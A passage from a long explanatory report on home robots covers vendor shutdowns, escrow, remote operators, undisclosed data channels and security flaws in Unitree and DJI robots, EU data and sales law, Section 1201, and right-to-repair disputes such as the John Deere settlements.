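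In a 2024 letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Electronic Frontier Foundation asked the Federal Trade Commission for stronger rules, including minimum support periods and core functions that work without the internet. Popular Science wrote that the second demand would be hard or impossible to meet for robots like Moxie, which send each question to a server. That objection was fair in 2024 but is weaker now that a robot's onboard computer can run a medium-sized language model, although such a computer might be too expensive for a $799 robot.

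### European sales law

Under a 2019 European Union directive, the seller must make sure a consumer gets the updates needed to keep a product working as the contract and the consumer's reasonable expectations require. If the product can't perform its functions without an online service, that service normally counts as part of the sale. The seller is liable if the service fails within two years of delivery, or within the service period promised in the contract if that is longer. The consumer can ask for a repair or replacement and, failing that, a price reduction or refund.

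Two years is short for a robot. Someone who bought a Neato in June 2023 would have passed that limit in June 2025, about four months before the company announced the shutdown. Some countries give buyers longer, and a public promise of five years might support a claim, but each buyer would have to argue that claim individually for a vacuum worth a few hundred euros. The Italian investigation helped many more people because one authority acted for all of them and its settlement reached back more than six years.

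Under the directive, the buyer's claim is against the seller, which helps when a vendor fails. If a family buys a robot from an electronics chain, the chain still owes them a remedy after the vendor has disappeared. But Embodied sold Moxie through its own website and 1X sells NEO directly, and customers who buy this way have no separate retailer to claim against.

### When the vendor has no money

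Most consumer law works by making companies pay for breaking their promises, which has little effect on a company that is about to close. Embodied could have promised ten years of support on every box in good faith and still shut down when its investor withdrew. A law requiring six months' notice would have made it pay for six months of servers with money it didn't have.

Owners also do badly when the company's remaining assets are divided. A lender whose loan is secured by those assets normally gets paid first, while a customer whose robot no longer works usually has an ordinary unsecured claim. US bankruptcy law gives some priority to consumers who paid for goods or services they never received, up to $3,800 each. That may help someone who was waiting for a robot or had prepaid for months of service, but it wouldn't normally cover the price of a robot that arrived and worked for a year.

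A sale can keep the service running, as it did for Roomba owners. But a buyer can often choose which of a bankrupt company's assets and contracts to take, and it may want the patents and the brand without the cost of supporting old robots.

One solution is to set aside money for the servers while the vendor is still solvent. Suppose that running them costs $3 per robot per month. If the vendor put $36 from each sale into a trust that its creditors couldn't touch, the trust could pay for a year of service after the vendor collapsed. This would have been much better for Moxie's owners, who had to rush to install an update in January. The cost would be higher for a robot that talks all day, but still small compared with the price of a humanoid.

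### What escrow would change

Businesses that depend on a supplier's software sometimes use escrow. The supplier deposits a copy of its source code and documentation with an independent company, which releases them to customers if the supplier fails. Aaron argued that escrow would have spared Moxie's owners from relying on Embodied's goodwill and on volunteers.

The source code alone wouldn't have been enough. To keep a cloud-dependent robot working, an escrow agent would need to hold:

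- the server software, with instructions for running it on an ordinary computer
- any model weights the vendor has the right to pass on
- a way to get new software onto the robot when the vendor's servers are gone, for example from a memory stick
- the signing key, or something else that makes the robot accept that software

The signing key is the most dangerous item on the list, because a single theft would put every robot the vendor had sold at risk. It would be safer to deposit an unlocking update that the vendor has already signed. Once released, the update would let each owner add her own key at the robot itself. The agent would never hold the vendor's key, and a thief who stole the update would still need physical access to each robot.

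Escrow also has legal limits. Section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code lets licensees of a bankrupt company's software keep using it, and can protect a right to get the code from escrow. It doesn't force the company to keep running servers or fixing bugs. Embodied also couldn't have deposited OpenAI's language model, which it didn't own. OpenMoxie solved that problem by having families open their own accounts, but a robot built around one supplier's planning model might not work as well with another.

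Someone would also have to check the deposit, because a vendor may update its robots every month and a two-year-old copy of the server software might not work with any of them. The escrow agent should test each major release by disconnecting a robot from the vendor and trying to run it from the deposited files alone. Testing costs money, and a struggling vendor would be tempted to skip it, so lawmakers would probably have to require escrow for it to protect ordinary households. They could start with robots that can do almost nothing without a server.

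## Who else can see through or steer the robot

The servers that make a robot useful also give other people access to a machine inside the owner's house. Vendors disclose some of this access and may sell it as a feature. They have also built channels into robots without telling buyers, and mistakes on their servers have let strangers in. An owner can set rules for the access she knows about. To find a hidden channel, she would have to study her robot's network traffic, and even that might not reveal a mistake on someone else's server.

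### Expert Mode

1X tells its customers openly that its staff may steer their robots. NEO works on its own by default, but an owner can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through a chore it doesn't know, according to 1X. The company calls this Expert Mode. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The owner chooses a time. She can also list the harder tasks she wants done, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.
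2. When the time comes, she lets the operator in with a voice command or through her phone. SMARTmania reported that the operators are 1X employees in the United States and can't connect whenever they like.
3. The rings of light where NEO's ears would be change colour for as long as the operator is connected.
4. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head, from about an adult's eye level. The operator can also hear what NEO hears, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*.
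5. NEO learns from the session, so it should need less help with a similar job next time.

The owner can end a session at any time, according to Shapiro's *1X’s NEO Home Robot Launches* (2025).

Early owners may need these sessions often. In the press trial where NEO nearly fell over, an operator steered every movement, and NEO still took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing. BGR estimated that a task lasting more than 30 seconds was probably too much for the robot alone. An owner can keep strangers out by never admitting an operator, but she then gives up many of the chores she bought NEO to do.

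There is little independent evidence of how Expert Mode works in ordinary homes, partly because the first production robots went to 1X's own staff. They may have been less bothered than most people would be by a colleague seeing inside their homes. In April 2026, 1X told customers that some would get their robots that year and others later.

1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark rooms that NEO must not enter. But blurring a face doesn't hide the letters on the table, as SMARTmania pointed out, and NEO can't clean a room it isn't allowed to enter. Blurring protects people better if the robot does it before sending the video, because then the clear images never leave the house. NEO's coloured lights help only people who can see the robot and know what the colours mean. If software controls the lights, someone who took over that software might also be able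 to stop them from changing.

A robot's recordings can reach people who were never meant to see them. This weakens a common defence of remote operators, which BGR reported, that people already give up some privacy when they let in a cleaner or a plumber. The comparison is fair for the operator's visit itself, but a plumber doesn't normally film the house. In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to the data collection. Contract workers in Venezuela labelled the pictures to train the company's AI, and some shared images in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling company both said the sharing broke their agreements.

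### What 1X promises and what its documents allow

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has described a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 provide data from their homes so that the company can improve the robot. But according to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X promises in its FAQ that owners can always opt out, and that it won't sell their data or use it to build a profile of them.

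Some data can leave the home even if the owner opts out. SMARTmania reported that NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task on its own, though 1X says it doesn't store that data. An owner who opts out can therefore expect the robot to keep working, but it may need an internet connection. Kathleen McGee, quoted by TechRadar, warned that it is hard to completely undo the use of data in training, because it has already affected the model's weights.

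The promises are clearer than the documents a customer accepts when she reserves a robot:

| Question | 1X's public promise | Pre-order terms and privacy policy |
|---|---|---|
| Can an operator connect without the owner's permission? | No | Not covered |
| Can the owner refuse to let 1X train on her data? | Yes, at any time | No specific right for robot data |
| Can another company get the data? | 1X doesn't sell it | 1X may sell or transfer personal information in a merger, sale or bankruptcy |
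| Can the authorities get it? | Not part of the promises above | 1X may disclose personal information when it believes in good faith that this is necessary or appropriate to comply with the law |

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) was written mainly for a website. It lists cookies, payment details and job applications, but not recordings from a robot's cameras or microphones. It also applies to "other interactions with us", so 1X could argue it covers the robot. The company can change the policy at any time by posting a new version, unless the law requires more.

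1X's pre-order terms make its public promises harder to enforce as a contract. Together with the privacy policy, they form the entire agreement about the pre-order, and they say that product information on the website isn't a warranty. They also limit 1X's liability under those terms to the $200 deposit. The Terms of Sale may resolve these problems. Until a customer has read them, she should treat the assurances about operators as a description of how 1X currently runs the service.

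The assurances still have some legal force. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false privacy promise as a deceptive practice, even if the promise appears only on a web page. This gives 1X a good reason to keep its promises, but the commission chooses which cases to bring, and a family can't force it to bring one.

The owner's consent also doesn't cover everyone else in the house. A babysitter or visiting friend may not know that NEO's ears change colour, or why. It would be considerate to tell them before a session, as one would before recording a video call.

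### The tunnel in Unitree's robot dog

In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1, a four-legged robot that the Chinese company Unitree had sold since 2021, contained a remote-access service called CloudSail. Unitree hadn't told buyers about the service, which started by itself and connected to a server whenever the robot could reach the internet.

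A home router normally blocks connections that start outside the house but lets devices inside start their own. The Go1 used this to open a "tunnel", a connection through which someone at the other end could send commands. Anyone with the key to the tunnel service could list the connected robots and look through their cameras. Many Go1s also kept the same factory password, so an intruder could log in, steer the robot and try to reach other devices on its network.

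The researchers found records of 1,919 robots, including some at American universities, that had connected to the service at some point. Their owners probably didn't know the service existed. The records don't mean that strangers had watched people through all 1,919 robots.

Unitree replied that the problem was a security vulnerability. It said hackers had illegally obtained the management key for a tunnel service run by another company, and that Unitree had changed the key and shut the service down by March 29. It also said it had stopped selling the Go1 about two years earlier and that newer models weren't affected.

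Shutting the tunnel was the right response, but the theft of the key explains only how outsiders got in. Unitree was responsible for installing the tunnel without telling buyers. Support engineers often use such tunnels to fix machines remotely, and someone may simply have left this one on. An owner couldn't tell an abandoned support tool from one meant for spying on her, and both would have exposed her to the same risks.

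### What the G1 sends to China

Researchers found a different undisclosed channel in the G1, Unitree's small humanoid. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes two programs that connect to servers in China. One reports the robot's physical condition, surroundings and activity every 300 seconds without notifying the user. The other manages over-the-air updates and receives commands.

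To read the encrypted traffic, the researchers recorded the data on the robot just before encryption. The connections opened within five seconds of the robot starting up, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a related paper on the same robot.

Both papers compare the robot to a Trojan horse, which goes further than their evidence. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a service that continuously captures sound through two microphones and passes it to other programs on the robot, and camera software that can stream video to the cloud. Its authors said their limited inspection didn't confirm that these channels were being used for surveillance. They did show that the G1 regularly sends data about itself to China and has the parts it would need to send sound and video as well.

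Even reports without sound or pictures can reveal a lot about a household. A robot that sends one every 300 seconds sends 288 a day. Someone who read a month of them might learn when the family usually uses the robot, and therefore when people are likely to be home. The vendor could also use the reports to spot a failing motor before it breaks. That is a good reason to collect some of this data, but it doesn't justify hiding the collection from owners.

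The channel for updates and commands matters more for control. Every vendor that sends over-the-air updates needs a similar channel, so finding one in a G1 doesn't show bad intent. But an update can change what the robot records and where it sends the recordings, so an owner who confirms that no video leaves her house today can't be sure that none will next month.

At the end of September 2025, after these findings and a separate report of a Bluetooth flaw, Unitree acknowledged that users had found security vulnerabilities and network-related problems. It said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. Fixing a security hole may not stop the telemetry, so a G1 owner who wants to know whether it has stopped would need to check her robot's traffic again after the update.

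### The man who reached 7,000 vacuums

In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal wanted to drive his new DJI Romo, a robot vacuum with a camera, using a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to write a program that connected to DJI's servers as the vacuum's app would. About 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people, in 24 countries, also responded.

Azdoufal told The Verge that he could steer the vacuums, watch live video from them and listen through their microphones. He could also see floor plans of people's homes and roughly where each robot was. When a journalist gave him the serial number of a Romo that a colleague was testing, he could tell that it was cleaning the living room and had 80% of its battery left.

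He got in without stealing a master password, because DJI's server checked that he was a genuine customer but didn't properly check which robots belonged to him. Security engineers call the first check authentication (who is this?) and the second authorisation (what may this person do?). A hotel would make the same mistake if it checked each guest's passport and then handed out keys that open every room.

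Encryption didn't prevent this because it protected only the connection between a Romo and DJI's server. A neighbour who intercepted the signal would have learned little, but the server could read the messages, and it sent them to a customer who should not have received them.

DJI said it found the flaw itself in late January and released fixes on February 8 and 10. The company told The Verge that the problem was solved, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed the journalist thousands of vacuums he could still reach. DJI explained that the first fix hadn't been applied to all its servers and that the second covered the rest. Owners didn't have to install anything. DJI also said that nearly all the improper access it found came from security researchers, though owners have no way to check this.

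The flaw probably didn't harm many people, because the person who reported it was a hobbyist who wanted to play with his own vacuum. But it's alarming that he could reach so many homes without trying. US restrictions on foreign-made robots cite flaws of this kind, though a company from any country could have made the same mistake.

### One credential and a whole fleet

The Go1 and the Romo had different flaws, but both let someone with one credential reach many robots. A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, a key or a login token. If one central service sends commands to every robot, someone with enough control over that service can command them all.

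This changes what an attacker can gain. Suppose breaking into the central service costs C dollars' worth of work, and access to each robot is worth v dollars to a criminal. With N robots connected, the attack is profitable if

N × v > C

If C is $100,000 and v is $50, the attack loses money against 1,000 robots and makes $400,000 against 10,000. In the second case the vendor has sold more robots, but its security is no worse. Unitree's founder, quoted in Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, said the company had built between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s by November 2026. 1X plans to be able to make more than 100,000 NEOs a year by the end of 2027.

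Suppose instead that the robots take commands only from inside the home, and that breaking into each one costs c dollars. An attack is profitable only if v is greater than c. If c is $500, a criminal who values each robot at $50 will leave them all alone. Local control gives much less protection against a stalker or a spy who cares about one particular house, because v could then be thousands of dollars.

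A vendor can also undo this advantage by building the same secret into every robot. The Bluetooth flaw that Makris and Finisterre reported in September 2025 affected the G1 and several other Unitree models, which all used the same encryption key for Wi-Fi setup. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot without going through Unitree's servers. The researchers warned that an infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range. Such an attack would spread faster through a laboratory or shop full of robots than between scattered houses.

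Flaws in central services are still quicker to fix. DJI closed its flaw for everyone by changing its own servers, whereas an offline robot may keep a known flaw permanently. Running that risk is reasonable for a vacuum on a private network, but less so for a humanoid that accepts Bluetooth connections from the street.

Vendors can reduce the danger without giving up remote access:

- Each robot can have its own key, and the server can check on every request that the account belongs to that robot. This would have stopped Azdoufal.
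- The robot can encrypt its video with a key that only the owner's phone holds. The server then passes on the video without being able to watch it, and neither can anyone who breaks into the server.
- The robot can require someone in the house to press a button before it accepts a remote operator, and end the session after an hour. A stolen staff password would then not be enough to steer it.
- A shutter can cover the camera, and a switch can cut power to the microphones, so that no software can turn them back on.

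The button would suit NEO, since 1X already promises that the owner approves each operator. At present a family has to rely on 1X's software and staff to keep that promise. If the robot enforced it, a mistake or a thief at 1X could do much less damage. But the owner couldn't pilot NEO from her office unless someone was at home to press the button. She might reasonably prefer to exempt her own phone, but then anyone who stole and unlocked the phone might be able to steer the robot too.

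### What the EU Data Act lets an owner demand

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives anyone who owns a connected product, or has a contract to use one, rights over the data it generates. A family that rented a NEO in Europe would therefore have the same rights as one that bought it.

Before the sale, the seller must tell the customer what kinds of data the product can generate and roughly how much. The seller must also say whether the product can generate data continuously, whether it stores the data on the device or on a remote server, and how to retrieve or delete it. A European shop selling a G1 would therefore have to tell buyers about its telemetry. Buyers would then learn about a previously undisclosed channel, as long as the seller obeys the law and knows what the robot does.

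After the sale, the user can demand a copy of the data that the vendor can readily obtain from the robot. The copy must be free, computer-readable and of the same quality as the vendor's own. She can have the data continuously and in real time where technically feasible. She can also tell the vendor to send it to someone else, such as a repair shop or a rival service, but not to the very large companies that the EU calls gatekeepers, which include Google's parent company.

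Robots put on the market after September 12, 2026 must also be designed to give users easy access to the robots' data, and direct access where that is relevant and technically feasible. 1X plans to start selling NEO outside the United States in 2027, so any NEO it sells in the EU will have to meet this requirement.

The right under the Data Act mainly covers raw data, such as joint positions and battery temperatures, and the information needed to understand it. It doesn't cover what the vendor works out from the data with its own methods. A family that spent a year teaching a robot about its kitchen may get the records of those lessons, but it can't use the Act to demand the robot's updated model weights. Camera footage is a harder case, because the Act's preamble excludes content that users record or transmit, and a robot's cameras record partly for navigation and partly for the owner.

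A vendor may withhold trade secrets if sharing them would probably cause it serious economic damage, and it can agree with the user to restrict access that would make the product dangerously insecure. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed also letting vendors withhold trade secrets when there is a high risk that they would leak to countries that protect them less well. The proposal would keep the user's basic right to her data, but it could affect someone who wants to send her robot's data to a repair company outside the EU.

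A vendor can meet every request for data and still keep collecting it. If the owner of a G1 asks Unitree for her robot's telemetry, she gets a copy and Unitree keeps the originals. The Act requires a contract with the user before the vendor can use data that isn't personal, but the vendor can include that permission in the terms she has to accept to set up the robot. Personal data has stronger protection under the EU's general privacy law, which lets people withdraw their consent and sometimes object to other uses. But that law also lets a company process data it needs to provide a service the customer asked for, such as the view of a room that a cloud-hosted robot needs to plan a chore.

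The larger problem is that the Data Act deals with the data a robot sends out and not with the commands used to steer it. Even if an owner gets a complete copy of her data and Unitree agrees never to use any of it, the update service could still accept a new program. To close that channel, she needs a way to block the connection itself, such as DJI's Local Data Mode, which stops the company's drone app from using the internet. The Data Act doesn't require a robot's vendor to offer such a setting, or to keep the robot working for an owner who blocks the connection at her router.

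## Digital locks and the right to repair

An owner who blocks the vendor's access to her robot may still be unable to replace a broken motor. The encryption and signature checks that protect a robot's software are digital locks, and if that software controls whether a replacement part works, they also limit who can repair the hardware. US copyright law can make it illegal to break such a lock, while newer repair laws require vendors to help people get past it.

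### How a lock reaches a motor

Suppose a humanoid's elbow motor fails and its owner buys an identical one from a scrapped robot. The screws and plugs fit, but the elbow may still not move because of parts pairing, the practice of using software to tie a part to one particular machine. A pairing system can work like this:

1. The vendor puts a chip with a unique serial number in each motor, and stores the numbers of the robot's own motors in its main computer.
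2. Whenever the robot starts, the computer reads every motor's number and compares it with the stored list.
3. If a number isn't on the list, the computer disables that motor, slows it down or shows a warning.
4. To add a number, a technician connects a diagnostic tool and logs in with a dealer's account. The vendor's server checks the account and sends the robot a new list carrying the vendor's signature.

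The owner can't edit the list herself, because she doesn't have the vendor's signing key.

Some replacement parts have to be matched to the robot. If a new shoulder sensor reads five degrees too high, the hand at the end of a 60-centimetre arm will be about 5 centimetres from where the software expects it. Someone has to measure that error and store a correction, but anyone with the right program could do this without the vendor approving the repair. Vendors also use serial numbers to detect counterfeit batteries and make stolen parts harder to sell. These are better reasons for checking parts, though a list of parts reported stolen would deal with theft without blocking every second-hand motor.

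The dealer login can hinder a repair before anyone replaces a part. If a robot stops with a fault code that only the dealer's tool can decode, the owner can't tell whether she needs a new motor or a new cable. Encrypted firmware makes it harder for another company to build a rival tool, since its engineers can't read the program to find out which commands the robot accepts.

Vendors also use locks to sell the same machine at several prices. Unitree sells its G1 humanoid in basic and EDU versions, but only supports "secondary development", which means writing your own programs to control the robot, on the EDU. Its Go2 robot dog also offers developer access on the EDU version but not on the cheaper Air and Pro. Part of the extra price can pay for hardware, such as a more powerful computer or extra joints. But someone who buys a basic G1 has no supported way to control it with an open model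 running on their own computer, even though the robot's motors could carry out the commands.

Selling a cheaper version with fewer functions is fair if the buyer knows what is missing. Repair law can help an owner restore what her robot did when it was new, but it doesn't entitle her to the functions of a more expensive model.

### Section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998, forbids getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress was mainly worried about copying of films and music. But copyright also protects software, so the ban can apply to someone who unlocks the firmware in a robot she owns. A court can award $200 to $2,500 in damages for each violation. Someone who breaks the law wilfully and for profit can also face a fine of up to $500,000 and up to five years in prison for a first offence.

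Courts disagree about how far the ban goes. In 2004, a federal appeals court ruled in favour of a company that sold universal remote controls for garage doors. It held that breaking a lock violates Section 1201 only if doing so is reasonably connected to copyright infringement. In 2010, the appeals court that covers California rejected that requirement in a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. A Californian who unlocks her robot to fix its elbow therefore takes a bigger legal risk than she would under the 2004 ruling, unless an exemption protects her.

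The Librarian of Congress grants exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024) contains the current set, which took effect on October 28, 2024. None was written for robots, but several may apply to one:

| Exemption | What it permits | Does it help a home robot's owner? |
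|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | Diagnosis, maintenance and repair | Yes, if the robot is designed primarily for consumers |
| Security research | Good-faith testing for security flaws | Yes, for example to investigate an undisclosed remote-access service |
| Voice assistants | Adding or removing software | Perhaps for a talking desktop robot, but probably not for a humanoid |
| Vehicles and farm machines | Diagnosis, repair and modification | Almost certainly not |

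The consumer-device exemption is the most useful. It covers a robot vacuum and should cover NEO, which 1X sells for domestic use. A G1 is a harder case because many buyers are laboratories. Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group, and the repair company iFixit asked for a wider exemption to cover commercial and industrial equipment. In 2024 the office extended repair rights to commercial food equipment, such as the ice cream machines at McDonald's, but not to industrial machines in general.

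Even for a home robot, the exemption defines repair as restoring a device to its original specifications and any authorised changes to them. An owner may therefore break a lock to make a new elbow work, but probably not to install an open model that can make an omelette, because that would be a modification. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* shows that the exemption for tractors and cars includes modification, while the one for consumer devices doesn't.

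It's less clear whether an owner may undo a restrictive update. She could argue that she was restoring the original specifications, and the vendor could reply that its update was an authorised change to them. It's also unclear whether an owner may get a robot working again after its server closes. There is an exemption for people who want to keep playing video games after the publisher shuts down the servers, but no equivalent for robots, so the owner of a robot like Moxie would have to argue that getting it to talk again is a repair.

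### Permission without a tool

The exemptions cover only the act of breaking a lock. Section 1201 separately bans making, selling or offering the public a tool or service designed mainly to break locks, and the Librarian can't grant exemptions from that ban. Elizabeth Chamberlain of iFixit wrote in *US Copyright Office Says You Can Fix McDonald's Ice Cream Machines* that, as a result, any McDonald's franchisee may hack its own machine but can't share the method with friends or sell a tool for doing it.

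The same restriction would make the repair exemption almost useless to most robot owners. Breaking encryption can take an expert months. If the expert could sell the resulting tool for $50, thousands of families could use it, but instead each family has to break the encryption itself. A permanent exception in the statute lets people share some tools for making independently written programs work with a device. This exception may protect a few projects, but volunteers would need a lawyer to tell whether theirs qualifies.

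The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the office reviewed 43 renewal petitions and announced on October 28, 2026 that it intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical-device repair, which drew enough opposition to need a full review. The exemptions for consumer-device repair and security research should therefore last until October 2030. The medical-device review could affect a robot sold as a medical device, for example to lift patients.

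The office has also sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions, together with the medical one, into ten classes, of which Class 8 concerns repair. Supporters have until December 7, 2026 to submit their first evidence, opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. The ban on tools will remain whatever the Librarian decides, unless Congress changes it.

### What John Deere's customers couldn't do

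The most developed dispute over repair locks involves tractors and combine harvesters made by Deere & Company (John Deere). One machine can have more than 20 electronic control units, small computers that each monitor or run a particular function. Deere machines in the United States contained 6.3 million of these units in September 2023, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2025) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and five states filed against the company.

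Replacement control units, and some replacement sensors and valves, don't work until someone installs Deere's software on them. Only Deere's authorised dealers had the program that could do this, Service ADVISOR. Farmers could subscribe to a weaker version for $3,160 in the first year, but it gave less diagnostic information and couldn't install the software. A farmer who had already fitted the new part still had to wait for a dealer, who generally charged $130 to $200 an hour.

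Farmers often couldn't tell in advance which repairs would need a dealer. In 14 families of Deere equipment, the FTC counted 2,958 fault codes that only a dealer could resolve. Just 185 of them, about 6%, came with a message to contact a dealer. A farmer might therefore spend a day of the harvest on a repair he had no way to finish.

In 2018 Deere's trade association committed its members to providing the information and tools that customers needed for repairs. Deere made a similar commitment in a 2023 agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation. Colorado passed a law the same year requiring manufacturers to share repair tools for farm equipment. The FTC alleged that Deere still gave the full program only to dealers, even in Colorado. According to the complaint, an employee expected the weaker tool to be too expensive for nearly all customers,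 but said that Deere then couldn't "be accused of not making it available."

Profit from parts explains much of Deere's restriction on software. Dealers used Deere's own parts for almost every repair, while farmers and independent mechanics often bought cheaper ones. Deere could therefore sell more parts by restricting the software.

### Safety and emissions

Deere defended its restrictions partly on environmental and safety grounds. Both concerns are reasonable in principle. Some owners of diesel vehicles remove emissions controls to get more power or save fuel, and a badly repaired combine harvester can injure someone.

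The best answer to the emissions argument is that the dealer tool installs software Deere has prepared, but doesn't let the technician change that software or see its source code. A farmer with the same tool could install the approved program on a new control unit, but would be no better able to write a program that switches off the emissions controls. The FTC also pointed out that makers of cars and diesel trucks already share repair tools in the United States, and that Deere does so elsewhere. The Environmental Protection Agency had said in guidance that emissions repair tools available to dealers should be available to owners too.

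In their complaint, the plaintiffs argued that Deere's concerns were a pretext. One dealer called environmental compliance "the magic bullet to kill Right to Repair Legislation". Messages like this are damaging, but the plaintiffs chose which ones to quote, and they were never tested at trial. The argument about how the tool works is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

A robot vendor could make a better safety argument for repair locks than Deere, since a humanoid works next to children. But a badly fitted or badly calibrated arm is dangerous whoever installed it. The vendor could supply a self-test that moves the new arm slowly through a set of positions, and the robot could keep its speed low until the arm passes. This would protect the family better than requiring the technician to have a dealer's password.

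### Where the Deere cases stand

The FTC and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere in January 2025, and Arizona, Michigan and Wisconsin joined them the next month. Deere called the case baseless and argued that it couldn't monopolise repair services it didn't directly provide, according to CBS News' *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*. On July 8, 2026, the two sides announced a settlement in which Deere admitted no wrongdoing.

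The settlement requires Deere to offer farmers and independent mechanics, on fair and reasonable terms, repair resources equivalent to those it gives its dealers. These resources must let them pair new electronic parts with a machine and restart it after an emissions-related shutdown. Deere must also let them disable and reset electronic locks for a repair, and has until December 31, 2026 to let them reprogram machines offline. When it gives a new repair tool to more than half of its US dealer locations, it must offer that tool to farmers and independent mechanics too. The terms are in the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), which the parties submitted to the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois.

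The order lasts ten years from the day the judge signs it. The FTC still listed the case as pending in late July, and in September Mondaq's *Right To Repair* described the settlement as proposed. Deere agreed to comply before the judge signs the order.

Farmers had brought their own class action in 2022. Deere agreed to pay $99 million, and the judge gave preliminary approval on May 18, 2026. According to Victoria, in *John Deere's $99 Million Repair Settlement Covers Owners Who Paid Deere Dealers*, the class includes well over 200,000 farmers who paid Deere or its dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 10, 2018. If all of them claimed, the average payment would be less than $495 before legal fees, roughly what a dealer charges for three hours of work. Farmers who paid for more hours of dealer labour will get more. The deadline for claims is December 31, 2026, and the court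 has postponed the final hearing planned for October 29. The settlement also requires Deere to change its repair practices for ten years. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit* explained that this settlement and the FTC's operate independently.

Lipton (2026) reported in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that repair campaigners welcomed the FTC's settlement, but that some people asked why the government hadn't gone to trial. The FTC's chairman, Ferguson (2026), had long favoured a settlement and argued that the decision to sue in 2025 had delayed relief for farmers by interrupting negotiations. He may be right that a quick agreement was better for farmers than years of appeals. But a trial would have been more useful to owners of other machines, because the settlement binds only Deere, while a ruling against the company could have guided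 courts in later cases.

An antitrust case like the FTC's against Deere would be harder to win against a robot vendor. The FTC relied on Deere's dominance in large tractors and combines, and on the cost of switching brands when a machine costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. No company dominates home humanoids that way yet. A government could still argue that each vendor has a monopoly over repairs to its own robots, but courts usually want evidence that customers couldn't have foreseen the repair restrictions when they bought the machine. For the next few years, robot owners will probably benefit more from repair laws than from antitrust suits.

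### What the repair laws require

A repair law can solve the problem that Section 1201 leaves. If the vendor has to give an owner the tool that opens a lock, she doesn't need to break it. Four US states have passed broad repair laws for electronics that took effect between January 2025 and September 2026, and the European Union has taken a different approach.

| Law | Applies from | Main duty | Limits on parts pairing | Does it cover home robots? |
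|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | January 1, 2025 | Share parts, tools and manuals | Yes | Vacuums, and very probably humanoids sold for the home |
| Colorado | January 1, 2026 | Share parts, tools and manuals | Yes | Probably both, including some robots bought by businesses |
| Washington | January 1, 2026 | Share parts, tools and manuals | Yes | Probably both, if sold to consumers |
| Texas | September 1, 2026 | Share parts, tools and manuals | No | Less certain, since legislators mainly had phones and computers in mind |
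| EU repair directive | July 31, 2026 | Repair listed products on request | Yes, for listed products | Neither |

Oregon's law covers electronic products that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes. A robot vacuum is clearly covered. NEO should be too, and 1X would struggle to argue otherwise because its own terms limit the robot to domestic use. A robot lawnmower may not be covered, because repair laws often exclude powered garden equipment.

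Oregon was the first state to restrict parts pairing. For products made after January 1, 2025, a manufacturer may not use pairing to stop a working replacement part from functioning, even one it never approved. It also may not use pairing to reduce performance or to show misleading warnings that the owner can't immediately dismiss. A working second-hand elbow motor would therefore have to function in the robot. Colorado and Washington have similar rules. In Texas, a manufacturer has to share its pairing tool if it gives one to its authorised repairers, but it may still pair parts.

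The US laws mainly entitle an owner to what the vendor supplies to its authorised repairers, on fair terms. This gives her a lot when the vendor has a network of repair shops, as Deere does, but may give her very little when the vendor responds to every fault by replacing the whole robot, because there may be no repair manual or spare parts to share. The laws also generally let vendors protect trade secrets, so an owner can't use them to demand source code or model weights.

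Oregon's attorney general can't seek penalties until July 1, 2027, when the maximum will be $1,000 a day for each violation. Those penalties would add up to a serious sum for a small vendor that ignored the law for a year, but Deere's experience in Colorado suggests that a repair law doesn't change a company's behaviour until someone enforces it.

The European directive requires the manufacturer to do the repair itself, free or at a reasonable price, even after the legal guarantee has expired. Manufacturers may not use contracts, hardware or software to impede repairs without a legitimate reason, and they must let independent repairers use compatible and second-hand parts that meet legal requirements. These rules would deal with many kinds of parts pairing, but they apply only to listed products, such as washing machines, dishwashers, phones and vacuum cleaners.

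The vacuum cleaner entry in the EU's right-to-repair list refers to a 2013 regulation that covers mains-powered models and expressly excludes robots. European consumers therefore have a right to have a mains-powered upright vacuum repaired, but not a robot vacuum. Humanoids aren't on the list either. The European Commission can add products once the EU has set repair requirements for them, so it could extend the right to robots without a new directive.

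The directive's changes to general sales law do help robot buyers. If a robot proves defective during the seller's liability period and the buyer chooses repair over replacement, the directive extends that period by 12 months. From February 18, 2027, a separate EU regulation on batteries is due to bar manufacturers from using software to block compatible replacements for portable batteries. This should help when a robot vacuum's battery wears out.

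### A new arm that the server rejects

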